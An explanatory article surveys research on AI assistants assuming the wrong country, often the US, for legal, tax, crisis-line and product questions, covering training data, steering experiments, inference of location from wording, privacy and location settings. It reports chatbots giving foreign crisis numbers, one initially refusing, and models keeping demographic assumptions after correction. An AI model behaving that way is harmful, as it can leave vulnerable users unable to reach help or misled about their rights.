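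In the audit, the seven models gave 420 replies in Chinese across all topics when they had no system prompt. About half described China's rules, and only one described the rules of any single country other than China or the United States. Judging roughly from these replies, the best this person can realistically hope for is a comparison that happens to include Germany, or a general answer that refers them to the national authority.

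Asking in English would help somewhat. About 27% of the English replies described either American or Chinese rules, and most of the rest were comparisons or general answers. But only 5 of the 420 replies described the rules of some other single country, so an answer specifically about Germany would still be unlikely.

If a model silently assumed that the user meant China, the mistake would be hard to notice. Both countries fund unemployment insurance through contributions from employers and employees, so much of an answer about China would sound right to someone in Berlin. But it would leave out Germany's requirement to report to the employment agency soon after learning that a job will end. People who report late can lose part of their benefit.

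Adding "in Germany" to the question would probably fix most of this with a large model. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the law of China, California and Germany with the jurisdiction given. In one scenario, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's later approval. In California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase.

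On multiple-choice questions about German law, GPT-5.6 got 98.7% right, Claude Opus 4.8 got 97.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 100%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because Yang and colleagues kept only questions that three other language models had answered the same way. The questions cover labour law but not unemployment insurance specifically. Even so, the scores suggest that a large model can often recall the German rule but fails to apply it because it has treated the question as being about another country.

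Small models may not have learned the rule. Qwen3-8B, which Wang and Suresh also tested, got 94.8% right on Chinese law and 57.1% on German law. Even the large models' answers may be hard to check. When Yang and colleagues compared the legal sources that models cited with the correct ones, GPT-5.6 scored 60 out of 100 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46. A worker who looks up the cited paragraph may find that it doesn't support the answer.

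A multi-country answer also has to attach each rule to the right country. In the hardest task in *CrossLex*, models had to match China, California and Germany to the right conclusions from a larger set. Claude Opus 4.8 matched all three correctly in 86.9% of cases, and GPT-5.6 in 43.7%. GPT-5.6 may have struggled with the format more than with the law, because it tended to get all three countries right or all three wrong. It got each country right about half the time, so if its mistakes were independent, it would have got all three right in only about 11% of cases. Occasional mix-ups between two countries would not produce this pattern.

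### Wrong-country answers in everyday use

Wang and Suresh cite two reports from outside research of AI advice based on the wrong country's rules. The magazine *CanadianSME* described accountants correcting AI-generated guidance that applied US tax rules to Canadian taxpayers during the 2026 tax season. A guide from the UK vendor Yerty warns that general chatbots apply foreign law to British employment disputes and miss tribunal deadlines. Neither is strong evidence of how often this happens, because the magazine relies on accountants, who see the cases that went wrong, and a vendor may gain from making general chatbots look risky.

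Journalists and researchers have documented the problem more directly for crisis lines, where a wrong number can matter within minutes. In *Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*, a test for the news site The Verge, Hart sent the same message to several chatbots from London in late 2025. He said that he was thinking of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line number. ChatGPT and Gemini gave British numbers straight away. Claude, DeepSeek and Character.AI gave American ones, though some also offered a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused at first. When he left out the reference to self-harm, it gave him resources in Florida, which Meta put down to a technical fault that it had since fixed.

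Developers chose some of these defaults. Earkick, a mental health app, gave Hart only American numbers, and its co-founder said the web version defaults to "US crisis contacts when no location had been given". Missing location data does not explain every mistake. Claude had given Hart American crisis lines, yet when he asked, it could tell that he was in London.

Hart sent one message from one city, apart from some checks through a VPN, a service that makes a connection appear to come from another country. A larger study by Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues in Poland found a similar problem. They sent 29 chatbots, most of them mental health apps, a series of increasingly alarming messages about suicide. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026).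 Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the wrong numbers were American, and that only just over half of the apps found the right number even after the researchers gave a location, so the missing country was only part of the problem for many of them.

*Between Help and Harm* (2025) reports similar results from tests of crisis conversations outside the United States, in which models commonly gave generic or American contact details. Its researchers consider such details useless and potentially harmful, because they undermine trust and keep people from reaching help when they are most vulnerable. Psychologists Hart interviewed also worried that someone in acute distress might give up after one number that doesn't work.

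## Why do models settle on these countries?

A model can assume the wrong country even when it can tell where the user is, as when Claude gave American crisis lines to a user in London. Four causes are plausible. Much of the English training text about laws and public services may be American. Models may learn local facts but not use them unless the prompt names the country. Training that carries knowledge from one language to another may replace local answers with American ones. Finally, the people who rate replies may prefer direct answers and see nothing wrong with American ones. Experiments give some support to the first three causes, but the evidence for the fourth is only indirect.

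### From "income tax" to the IRS

Training raises the probability a base model gives to whichever word came next in its training text, so its probabilities end up close to the proportions in that text.

Suppose 100 sentences in the training text begin "Send your income tax return to", and 70 continue with the IRS, 15 with the British tax authority, 10 with the Canadian one and 5 with the Australian one. A well-trained model will give the IRS a probability of about 0.7. If it always picks the most probable continuation, it will name the IRS every time, although 30 of the 100 sentences continue with another agency. The rest of the answer then tends to be about American taxes too, because text that mentions the IRS often also mentions Form 1040 and the 15 April deadline.

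Other words in the sentence change which agency a model is likely to name. If the sentence starts with "In Australia", nearly all the matching text names the Australian agency. The German word "Einkommensteuer" mostly appears near "Finanzamt", the name for a tax office in both Germany and Austria. This would explain why the language of a question changes which country the model assumes, and why the language often doesn't narrow it to one.

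The numbers in this example are invented, but published figures make an American majority in English text plausible. According to figures collected in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, English made up about 93% of the training text for GPT-3 and about 90% for Llama 2 and Claude 2, compared with 50% to 60% of the web. Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and newer training data may contain less English.

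Much of the English text that models train on comes from the United States. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) located the servers behind 100,000 web addresses from each of five text collections and found that most were in the United States. This is a rough measure, since a bakery in London may rent a server in Virginia. *AboutMe* (2024) used the places named in websites' descriptions of themselves, and most of the websites it could locate were American or British. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that a significant part of C4, a widely used collection of web text, came from addresses ending in .gov, which are reserved for US government bodies. The addresses of some other English-speaking countries contributed less.

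American spelling is also more common. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* counted pairs such as "color" and "colour" in six collections of training text, and the American form made up 73% to 87% of the total. But spelling is only loosely related to subject matter. An American newspaper can report on Australian tax, and Indian writers mostly use British spelling.

These figures fit the explanation but don't test it. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) comes a little closer to a test by comparing what models wrote about 110 cultures with the text they were trained on. Models had memorised far more about cultures that the text mentioned often. They also tended to produce common items that belong to no particular culture rather than specific ones they had memorised. The link between the training text and the models' output is still a correlation,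 because the researchers did not change the training text.

In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained small models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English-language news. Some models saw each article's web address, country and continent before the text, while others saw the same articles without these labels. They then asked every model 1,700 questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", each for two countries with different answers, and named the country each time. A model passed a question if it ranked the right answer above the other country's answer both times.

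With 1 billion parameters, the model trained without labels passed 6.0% of the time and the one trained with labels passed 7.8%. With 3 billion parameters, the figures were 21.4% and 24.1%. Training without information about where each text came from therefore seems to make it harder for a model to attach facts to countries, but the effect is small. The researchers trained each model only once, so part of the difference could be luck. The web address alone gave nearly all the benefit in predicting news text, probably because it often reveals both the country and the publication.

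When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent's news out of the training data, the models became worse at predicting that continent's articles, even when they had labels. This confirms that regional coverage matters, but not that it determines which country a model assumes by default. A direct test would train models on different shares of American text, then ask them questions that name no country.

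### Knowing the local answer without giving it

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green", the usual colour in Japan, when asked about pumpkins there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to introduce the "explicit–implicit localization gap", the difference between how well a model gives local answers when the prompt names the country and how well it does so when only the language suggests it.

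Researchers tested seven models on questions about names, cities and culture in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had two options, one of them American. The researchers compared English questions that began with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey" with Turkish questions that gave no country. The gap between the two was usually more than 10 percentage points. It averaged 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter version. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gap.

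The largest gap, 68 points, was for Aya, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, in Bengali. Some of the gap may reflect weak Bengali rather than a failure to choose Bangladesh, because the comparison changes both the language and the country information.

Veselovsky and colleagues therefore looked inside the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Each layer of a model computes numbers called activations as it processes text. The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one question into another. For example, they asked in English whether a common name "here" was (1) George or (2) Sergey, and asked the same question in Russian with the options labelled A and B. They then copied the activations at the end of the Russian question into the English question, one layer at a time.

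The different labels make it possible to tell what the copied activations contain. An answer of "B" means they already contain the finished answer to the Russian question, while "2" means they contain something about Russia that the model then applies to the English options. Activations from early layers had little effect, and those from late layers mostly produced the Russian question's letter. Activations from about layers 23 to 30, out of 42, made the model much more likely to choose the local name by its number. At the same layers, activations copied from a prompt that named the country had a stronger effect. Language therefore seems to work through the same part of the model as a named country, but more weakly.

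The researchers then tried to strengthen that signal directly, which is known as steering:

steering vector = average activations with the country named − average activations without it

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

The table shows the percentage of questions that got the local answer.

| Country | Country not named | Steered with the country's own vector | Steered with the average of other countries' vectors | Country named |
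|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 77.7 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 74.4 | 69.1 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 70.1 | 67.8 | 91.3 |

Without a named country, the model did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Steering with the country's own vector closed between 25% (France) and 63% (Russia) of the gap.

Steering doesn't teach the model the answers, so in this experiment the model must already have held many of the local facts without using them. A vector built only from questions about names even raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. The average of other countries' vectors brought a similar improvement when every option came from a different country, which suggests that it doesn't work simply by pushing the model away from the American option. The experiment can't explain why the model favors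 the American answer without steering.

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, found similar hidden knowledge in creative writing. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into components that people can often interpret. One component in Gemma 2 responded to olives and olive oil and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. When the prompt named no country, 33.1% of the model's texts most closely matched the United States pattern and 26.9% the United Kingdom pattern.

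Strengthening a country's components (steering) often worked better than naming the country in the prompt. Two language models acting as judges found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text more faithful in 24%. Results varied widely by country. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand, but for Egypt it won only 5 of 25 and lost 11.

### An American starting point

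If a model already assumes the United States, naming that country in the prompt should change the model's activations little. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about everyday customs in 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a present straight away. It recorded the activations of three models just before each answer, with and without the country in the prompt. In all three models, naming the United States changed the activations least. The more a country's name changed the activations, the more it tended to improve the answers for that country, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

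One of the three models was Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, so a Chinese developer doesn't guarantee a Chinese default. But all the prompts were in English, and the models might default to other countries in another language. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) tested another Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, on questions about subjective concepts. Adding "I am from" and a country changed its answers least often when the country was China, which suggests a Chinese default. The default may therefore depend on the model and the subject as well as the language.

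Models lack some local knowledge, and better selection can't make up for that. Even when the prompt named the country, the advice from Arif and colleagues' models matched the documented custom in only 58% to 75% of cases. When the prompt also stated the custom, the figure rose to at least 92%.

Other information in the prompt can also override what a model knows. Arif and colleagues gave the models false statements about a country's customs. Llama 3.1 8B then gave the right answer to only 26% of the questions it had answered correctly from the country's name alone. The figure rose to 89% when they stopped the model from using the false statement while it wrote its answer. Saying the statement came from a guide to local customs made all three models more likely to accept it. Something similar could happen when a web search returns a page about the wrong country, but this experiment did not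 test that.

Researchers have not agreed on where in a model the country takes effect. Veselovsky and colleagues found the middle layers of Gemma 2 most important, while *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) found the effect mainly in the last third of the layers across 17 models. That study used names from mythology, and its subject and method could explain the difference. A model may also store information about a culture in layers well before those where that information affects the answer.

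### When languages share their answers

Developers want a fact that a model learned in English to be available in Korean too. Cross-lingual alignment encourages this by making a model treat translations of the same question alike. This helps with "What percentage of the body is water?" but can do harm with "What is the emergency number?", because the model may give 911 to a Korean speaker in Seoul.

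Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, measured both effects in the 12-billion-parameter base version of Google's Gemma 3. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions in six languages. One set covered academic and professional subjects, where the answer should be the same everywhere. The other covered everyday local knowledge, with the country's name removed so that the model had to infer the country from the language.

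The researchers compared four methods with the unaligned model. The mildest form of training, which used 6,000 English instructions and replies translated into all six languages, raised accuracy on universal questions by 0.9 percentage points. Another method also pulled the activations for translated sentences closer together, and raised accuracy by 2.3 points. A third trained the model to prefer replies in the language of the question, and raised accuracy by 1.9 points. The last steered activations towards English without any training, and raised accuracy by 0.3 points.

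All four methods made the model worse at local questions. Training on translated instructions hurt the least. Training the model to prefer replies in the question's language hurt the most, lowering its score on local questions by 3.4 points, which was more than it gained on universal ones.

About 40% of the local questions had an American or British answer among the options. All three versions chose these answers more often in other languages as training went on. Since every version started from the same model, this is good evidence that alignment training can itself push answers towards the United States and Britain, whatever text the model originally learned from. It doesn't show how much alignment training contributes to this tendency in commercial assistants, which may use different methods and far more data.

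Some of the loss may also come from the scoring. The test accepted only Spain's answer in Spanish and South Korea's in Korean, so a change from Spain's answer to Mexico's would have counted as a loss of local knowledge.

Han and colleagues then checked whether the local knowledge was still there. When they steered the model trained on translated instructions towards local answers, its accuracy on local questions rose from 46.9% to 48.1%. Steering at a deeper layer worked better, but models with stronger alignment responded less. The researchers conclude that some local knowledge is permanently lost. They may be right, but failing to recover it with one technique doesn't prove that it is gone.

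Training that isn't meant to align languages may also weaken a model's local answers. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) found that training models on general language-understanding tasks could erode their cultural knowledge. The loss was greater when the training changed parts of the model that contained many of the units involved in cultural understanding.

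### The people who rate replies

Many developers also train assistants on human ratings. Raters compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training pushes the assistant towards replies that score well. Suppose a rater in Chicago compares two replies to the tax question, "31 December" and "Which country do you pay tax in?" They may well prefer the date, because it is direct and right for them, though it would be wrong for a rater in Sydney. If most raters lived in the United States, this training would reward the assistant for assuming, without saying so, that users live there too.

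Raters' preference for direct answers could explain why a model guesses a country instead of asking, but not why it guesses the United States. For that, raters would also have to live mostly there or be unable to spot an answer that is wrong elsewhere.

None of the experiments above varied who the raters were. The closest evidence comes from *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, which examined 21 public datasets for training models after they have learned to predict text. American forms made up 81% of the regional spellings and words in the data on preferences, rewards and safety, compared with 76% across all the datasets. But the share was higher in example chats, at 84%, so the American lean is not limited to rated data. American spelling also doesn't show where the raters live, since they may be judging text that other people or models wrote.

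The same study compared five model families before and after this later training, which strengthened the preference for American over British wording in all five. The raters' influence could explain this, but the example replies could explain it equally well, because the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

Mor-Lan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models listed more answers per question than base models did, which suggests that their training did not reward only direct answers that assume one country. To test the influence of raters properly, a developer could have people in Chicago, London and Sydney compare the same replies, train a separate assistant on each group's choices, and see whether the three assistants assume different countries.

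## What can a model infer from wording alone, and should it use it?

Given enough text, models can usually work out which country a writer lives in from the wording as well as the language, but they are wrong far more often for some nationalities than for others. Whether an assistant should act on such a guess depends largely on what the guess is for. Wrongly guessing that someone prefers litres to gallons is a small nuisance, but a guess about someone's immigration status can hurt them even if it is right.

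### What wording gives away

Regional words can be more revealing than spelling. *DiaLLM* (2026), a study of English dialects, looks for words such as "arvo" (afternoon) in Australia, "prepone" (bring forward) in India and "nowt" (nothing) in Britain. It also links grammatical features such as "informations" and "I am understanding" to Indian English. But an Australian with a question about tax has little reason to write "arvo", so many messages contain no such clue.

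Units and scripts can also point to a country. A summer temperature of 95 degrees must be in Fahrenheit, so the writer is probably in the United States. People who write Punjabi mostly use the Gurmukhi script in India and a form of the Arabic script in Pakistan.

Several weak clues together can identify a place the text never names. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post about traffic near the "Industrial Area" roundabout, a mall crowded before Maghrib (the Muslim sunset prayer), and paying 28 for snacks and karak, a spiced tea. People drink karak in several Gulf countries, but the karak, the price and the Industrial Area together strongly suggest Qatar.

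People writing in a second language often carry over habits from their first. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, tested whether Llama 3.1 could identify the first language of people learning English. They masked names, places, nationalities and non-English words. Before each text they put a sentence saying that a learner with a particular first language had written it, and then calculated how probable the model found the text:

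score(language) = log P(word 1 | language) + log P(word 2 | language, word 1) + …

They repeated this for every candidate language and chose the one with the highest score. With nine candidates, the 70-billion-parameter model was right for 96% of exam essays and 92% of essays from an online writing service. With six candidates, it was right for 84% of transcripts of spoken English. The model may have seen the exam essays in training, but the other two sets were not public when Meta released it.

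An assistant would find this much harder. The texts averaged between 193 and 472 words, and accuracy often rose sharply between 50 and 150 words, but a question like "When does the tax year end?" has six. The test also had equal numbers of writers for each language, so the method could ignore how common each language is among real users. Knowing a user's first language also doesn't establish which country's rules they need, since the Chinese speaker who works in Berlin needs German ones.

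### How well models guess where people live

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles with about 11 comments each. In one example, based on real comments, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 deduced that the writer was in Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre. Overall, GPT-4 gave the right location 86% of the time. GPT-4 was still right about 55% of the time after a commercial tool removed explicit places, names, dates and similar details.

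These figures probably overstate how much ordinary writing reveals. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details, and scored GPT-4 only on the 232 locations they could themselves infer with reasonable confidence. The results measure how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader, who could also see the names of the forums.

In a newer study, *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and asked them which country they lived in. The researchers removed messages in which people stated facts such as their age, religion or ethnicity, then prompted Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) to name each person's country.

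| Country | Users | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

That is about 81% of all users. For at least half of the people whose country the model got right, the first 5% of their messages was enough. But people had written roughly a thousand messages each on average, so 5% could still mean dozens.

In one run, 113 of the 124 guesses outside the four countries were the United States or the United Kingdom. In the model's explanations, technical skill often counted as a sign of living in the West, and fluent English without local slang or currency as a sign of living in the United States. Such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these match the errors. They suggest another form of the US default, in which a lack of local clues counts as evidence that someone is American.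 Many Brazilians avoided this because they wrote in Portuguese.

It is unclear how much of the success came from subtle clues. Zaman and Garimella say in their introduction that they removed named entities, which would include places, but they say in their method description that they used the tool for finding such entities only in a separate audit. If place names stayed in, a message mentioning Lagos could have revealed the answer.

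A single conversation reveals much less than months of messages. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, to infer seven facts about the user from each of 7,481 real conversations. The model did better than always guessing the most common group for gender and English proficiency, but not for age, education, marital status, ethnicity or religion. The study did not test country, which may be easier to infer because people mention local places and prices.

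### Showing users what a model assumes about them

A model may form an estimate of its user even when nobody asks for one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such estimates in the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat. They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a particular age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's activations:

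probability that the user belongs to a group = σ(w · x)

Here x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights the probe learns, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model had formed an estimate of the user. Garg found that a classifier that saw only the words of the conversations was right 92% to 98% of the time. The conversations were written to reveal these facts about the user, so a probe could succeed by picking up traces of the words.

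Chen and colleagues' second experiment is stronger evidence. They shifted the activations towards one group or another, much as Veselovsky and colleagues did with countries, and compared the answers. The answers changed in the expected direction for 93% to 100% of the questions. For example, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers shifted it towards a user of low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights. This shows that the activations can affect answers, but not how much they do in ordinary conversations.

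The researchers then built a dashboard that showed the estimates beside the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people, mostly students and researchers, tried it. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70% of the time for men and 59% for women. Five people were uncomfortable seeing the estimates and seven worried about privacy, but most participants strongly wanted to see them. One participant said that if the chatbot was always going to make such estimates, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

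Later work has tried to trace how these estimates arise. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had a model fill in a Wikipedia-style box about a user who had, for example, said they loved lifting weights. The researchers looked for the units that led the model to state a gender. They call their examples relatively contrived and leave fuller study to others.

Neither study covered the user's country, but "Country: United States" would be an obvious line to add to the dashboard. If the model instead states its assumption, the user has much the same chance to correct it, and this doesn't require access to the model's activations. Asking the model what it has assumed is less reliable. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes earlier research which found that models do not report tailoring their answers in this way when asked.

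### The case for using the clues

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, give the example of the question "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests an American, so "brown" is a good answer, while someone who writes "colour" probably means a black and white ball. They call it implicit personalization when a model infers a user's background from the way they write and adapts its answer to it. The model could instead describe both balls, which is accurate but longer than most people need.

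Some of the people who tried the dashboard also saw advantages. Six compared the chatbot's picture of them to the way people treat each other, and one man among them found it reassuring. He objected when the chatbot kept suggesting dresses, but only because it had guessed wrong. He would have welcomed stereotypical suggestions for men.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models already adapt to British and American wording by writing pairs of questions that differed only in words such as "color" and "colour" or "metro" and "tube". All seven models gave significantly different answers to the two versions. However, the test measured only how similar the two answers were, not whether the British wording led to the British answer. The results are good evidence that small differences in wording change a model's answers, but they only weakly support the claim that these changes make the answers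 more suitable.

Jin and colleagues argue that no single rule can settle when this is acceptable. They propose asking three questions about each use:

- Does the adapted answer do more good than the general one, and for whom?
- Does using the person's background break a law, such as one on privacy or discrimination?
- Would people accept the practice after discussing it, and do users know about it and consent?

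They consider it good to adapt an answer to the user's culture, but wrong to give students worse help because of how they write. They see agreeing with someone's false beliefs as a mixed case, because it may please the user but harms society.

### Privacy, stereotypes and people who move

Inference from wording raises a privacy concern because people may reveal facts they never chose to share. Staab and colleagues warn that someone could combine an inferred location with public records to identify who wrote anonymous posts. Removing names only partly protects against this. *Beyond PII* (2025) found that tools for cleaning text do little about indirect clues, such as a landmark that identifies a city.

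How serious this is depends on what happens to the inference. An assistant that guesses "Britain", gives a distance in miles and keeps no record has learned little the user would mind, but a company that stores the guess and sells it to advertisers has built a profile. Users seem to make a similar distinction. In a study that *Synthesis Smuggling* (2026) cites, people were more uncomfortable with companies passing inferred information to others than with the chatbot's provider keeping it.

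Stereotyping is a separate problem, because an inference can lead to worse treatment even if it stays private. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) summarises research in which models gave biased replies after inferring a user's race, gender, age or income, and notes that users may not know this is happening. Jin and colleagues looked for such effects by having models write essays from prompts in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language learners. They conclude that essay quality differed only for Alpaca, an early open model, but by their own threshold it also differed between at least two of the styles for five of the other six models. No style consistently got the worst essays.

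Models can also give unequal answers without guessing who the user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues placed questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics after real conversations. The models' average recommended salary differed by at most $571 between the most distinct groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation mattered most. Talking about a job search led to lower recommendations, and younger people did that more often. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions, which makes sense if the models were reacting to the topic.

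Wording often reveals where people learned a language rather than where they live now, which is the most practical objection to relying on it for questions about laws and public services. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that someone may write in British English while living in the United States. Migrants and travellers are the people most likely to need rules from a country that doesn't match their wording. Correcting the model may not be enough. *Synthesis Smuggling* cites controlled tests in which models kept making the same assumptions about users' demographics even after users had described themselves differently.

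### What "colour" and "petrol" can justify

Suppose someone asks, "Does the colour of a car affect how much petrol it uses in summer?" The words "colour" and "petrol" suggest that the writer learned English outside the United States, in a country such as Britain, Ireland, India or Australia. An assistant can reasonably answer in litres and degrees Celsius. The wording doesn't show whether the writer uses miles or kilometres, because British roads use miles and Australian roads use kilometres. If the answer includes a distance, the assistant can give both.

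Now suppose the same person says they live in Chicago and asks whether they can start a new job next month. An assistant could infer from "colour" and "petrol" that they are on a temporary visa, and warn them that they may not be allowed to change employers. The clues are the same as before, but they are poor evidence of immigration status.

If, to use invented numbers, 2% of adults in Chicago are on temporary visas, and 30% of them use these spellings and words but only 1% of everyone else does, then out of 1,000 adults, 6 visa holders and about 10 other people would write this way (20 × 0.3 and 980 × 0.01). The wording is 30 times as common among visa holders, yet guessing that the writer is on a temporary visa would be wrong for about 10 of those 16 people. Those 10 might include permanent residents, or American citizens who grew up in London.

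The three questions from Jin and colleagues also give different results for the two uses.

| Question | Choosing units | Guessing immigration status |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do more good than a general answer? | Usually, because it saves the reader a conversion and a mistake is easy to spot | Rarely, because a wrong guess brings in the wrong rules and a right one may alarm the user |
| Does it break a law? | Very unlikely | Possibly, especially if someone stores the guess or uses it in decisions about jobs or housing |
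| Would people accept it? | Most probably would | Many would object, particularly if nobody had told them |

Even if the wording identified visa holders 95% of the time, many of them would still not want a company to hold a record of their status. The assistant can avoid guessing by briefly explaining how the rules differ for citizens, permanent residents and people on work visas. The person in Chicago can then find their case without telling the assistant which one it is.

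## What do connection location and user profiles add, and what goes wrong?

A service can often estimate a user's location even when the message gives no clue, and pass that estimate to the model. This helps most when the user's language doesn't match their country. Żatuchin found in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) that someone in Berlin who asks ChatGPT in Turkish about accounting software mostly gets German products. But models don't always use the location they receive. The same question asked in English from Tallinn or Istanbul brought up no local products. Models also make the opposite mistake and mention the user's country where it's irrelevant, for example in a metaphor about time.

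### How a location reaches the model

ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from their IP address, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. If someone near San Francisco asks for good restaurants nearby, ChatGPT may rewrite the request as "top restaurants San Francisco" before searching. It may share the estimated location with outside search companies, but not the IP address. Users can also share their device's location, which is more precise, but this setting is off by default.

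The estimated location can be wrong, for example if the user connects through a VPN. ChatGPT may also take a city from its saved memories, and that city will be out of date if the user has moved.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says Gemini can also use the home and work addresses in a user's Google account. For questions about law and public services, a home address is usually better evidence than the connection's location, because the Londoner on holiday in Sydney still has a home address in London.

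DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai service passes less information to models. It gives them the date, the user's time zone and the units used in their region, and shares the user's city only if they turn that setting on. The units let a model choose between litres and gallons without being given the user's city.

Developers who build their own assistants can supply a user's location in the system prompt ("You are a helpful assistant for a user in Norway"), in a short profile before the user's message (with a line such as "Location: Norway"), or in the settings of the model's web search tool. OpenAI's developer guide *Web search* describes fields for the country, city, region and time zone. Anthropic offers the same four fields and requires at least one when a developer uses the location setting.

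### A US default in the software

Leaving the search tool's location empty can lead a model to guess that the user is in the United States. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes asking GPT-5.5 "What country am I in?" Without the search tool, the model replied that it didn't know. With the tool available but no location set, it answered that the user was probably in the United States, even when it didn't search. Asked why, it quoted the instruction "The user is in an estimated location of United States."

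The data the developer got back from OpenAI's server showed that the server itself had set the tool's country to the United States. This is better evidence than the model's description of its own instructions, which can be wrong. Another participant asked a question in Japanese and got a reply that mentioned no supplied location, and the two did not settle why their results differed.

Someone who replied to the developer called the behaviour expected and recommended setting the location explicitly. The developer objected that they didn't know where their users were. The developer had already worked around the problem by sending the location setting with no country in it.

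This kind of US default comes from a software setting rather than from the model's training data or the people who rated its replies, so it is much easier to fix. But it could easily mislead researchers who test a model through the API with web search on and no location set. They may think they are measuring only the model's own assumptions, when the software's default location also affects the results.

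### Separating language from connection

Most people who write in Estonian connect from Estonia, so ordinary use doesn't show whether language or connection location affects the answer. Żatuchin varied the two separately in 234 runs of ChatGPT and the OpenAI API on 29 and 30 August 2026. He used ChatGPT through connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn, without logging in, so that no account history could influence the answers. His main question was about accounting software for freelancers, and he asked it six times in each combination of language and city.

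| Connection | Language | Most common local product | Answers naming it (of 6) | Answers naming a global product (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | German | Lexware | 6 | 0 |
| Berlin | English | Lexware | 3 | 6 |
| Oslo | Norwegian | Fiken | 6 | 0 |
| Oslo | English | Fiken | 1 | 6 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | Paraşüt | 6 | 0 |
| Istanbul | English | None | 0 | 6 |
| Tallinn | Estonian | Merit Aktiva | 6 | 1 |
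| Tallinn | Russian | Merit Aktiva | 4 | 6 |
| Tallinn | English | None | 0 | 6 |

Żatuchin describes language as a gate that determines whether local products appear at all. That fits the results for Istanbul and Tallinn, but not Berlin, where at least half of the English answers named a German product.

Connection location also affected the answers. When he asked in Turkish from Berlin, five of the six answers named Lexware and one named Paraşüt, the most common product in the answers from Istanbul. ChatGPT replied in Turkish, with openings such as "If you work as a freelancer in Germany". The Russian answers from Tallinn named Estonian products and no Russian ones.

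Żatuchin's results suggest that ChatGPT can answer in the user's language about the country they live in, at least when it has their connection location. That would help people like the Chinese speaker in Berlin, who would be unlikely to get an answer about Germany from a model without their location. However, Żatuchin didn't test questions about law or benefits.

The English answers from Tallinn are harder to explain. Two of the six mentioned that the user was in Estonia and that Estonian rules on value-added tax and electronic invoices favoured a locally focused product. Yet they listed five global products and no Estonian one. Żatuchin had expected some Estonian names, because Estonian accounting companies publish information in English for foreigners who run businesses there.

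Veselovsky and colleagues found that models often contain local facts they don't use unless the prompt names the country. Here, ChatGPT apparently had the country and still didn't use it. The web search may be the cause rather than the model, since English searches may mostly return pages about global products. ChatGPT showed no sources for these answers, so Żatuchin could not rule this out.

### How far to trust six answers

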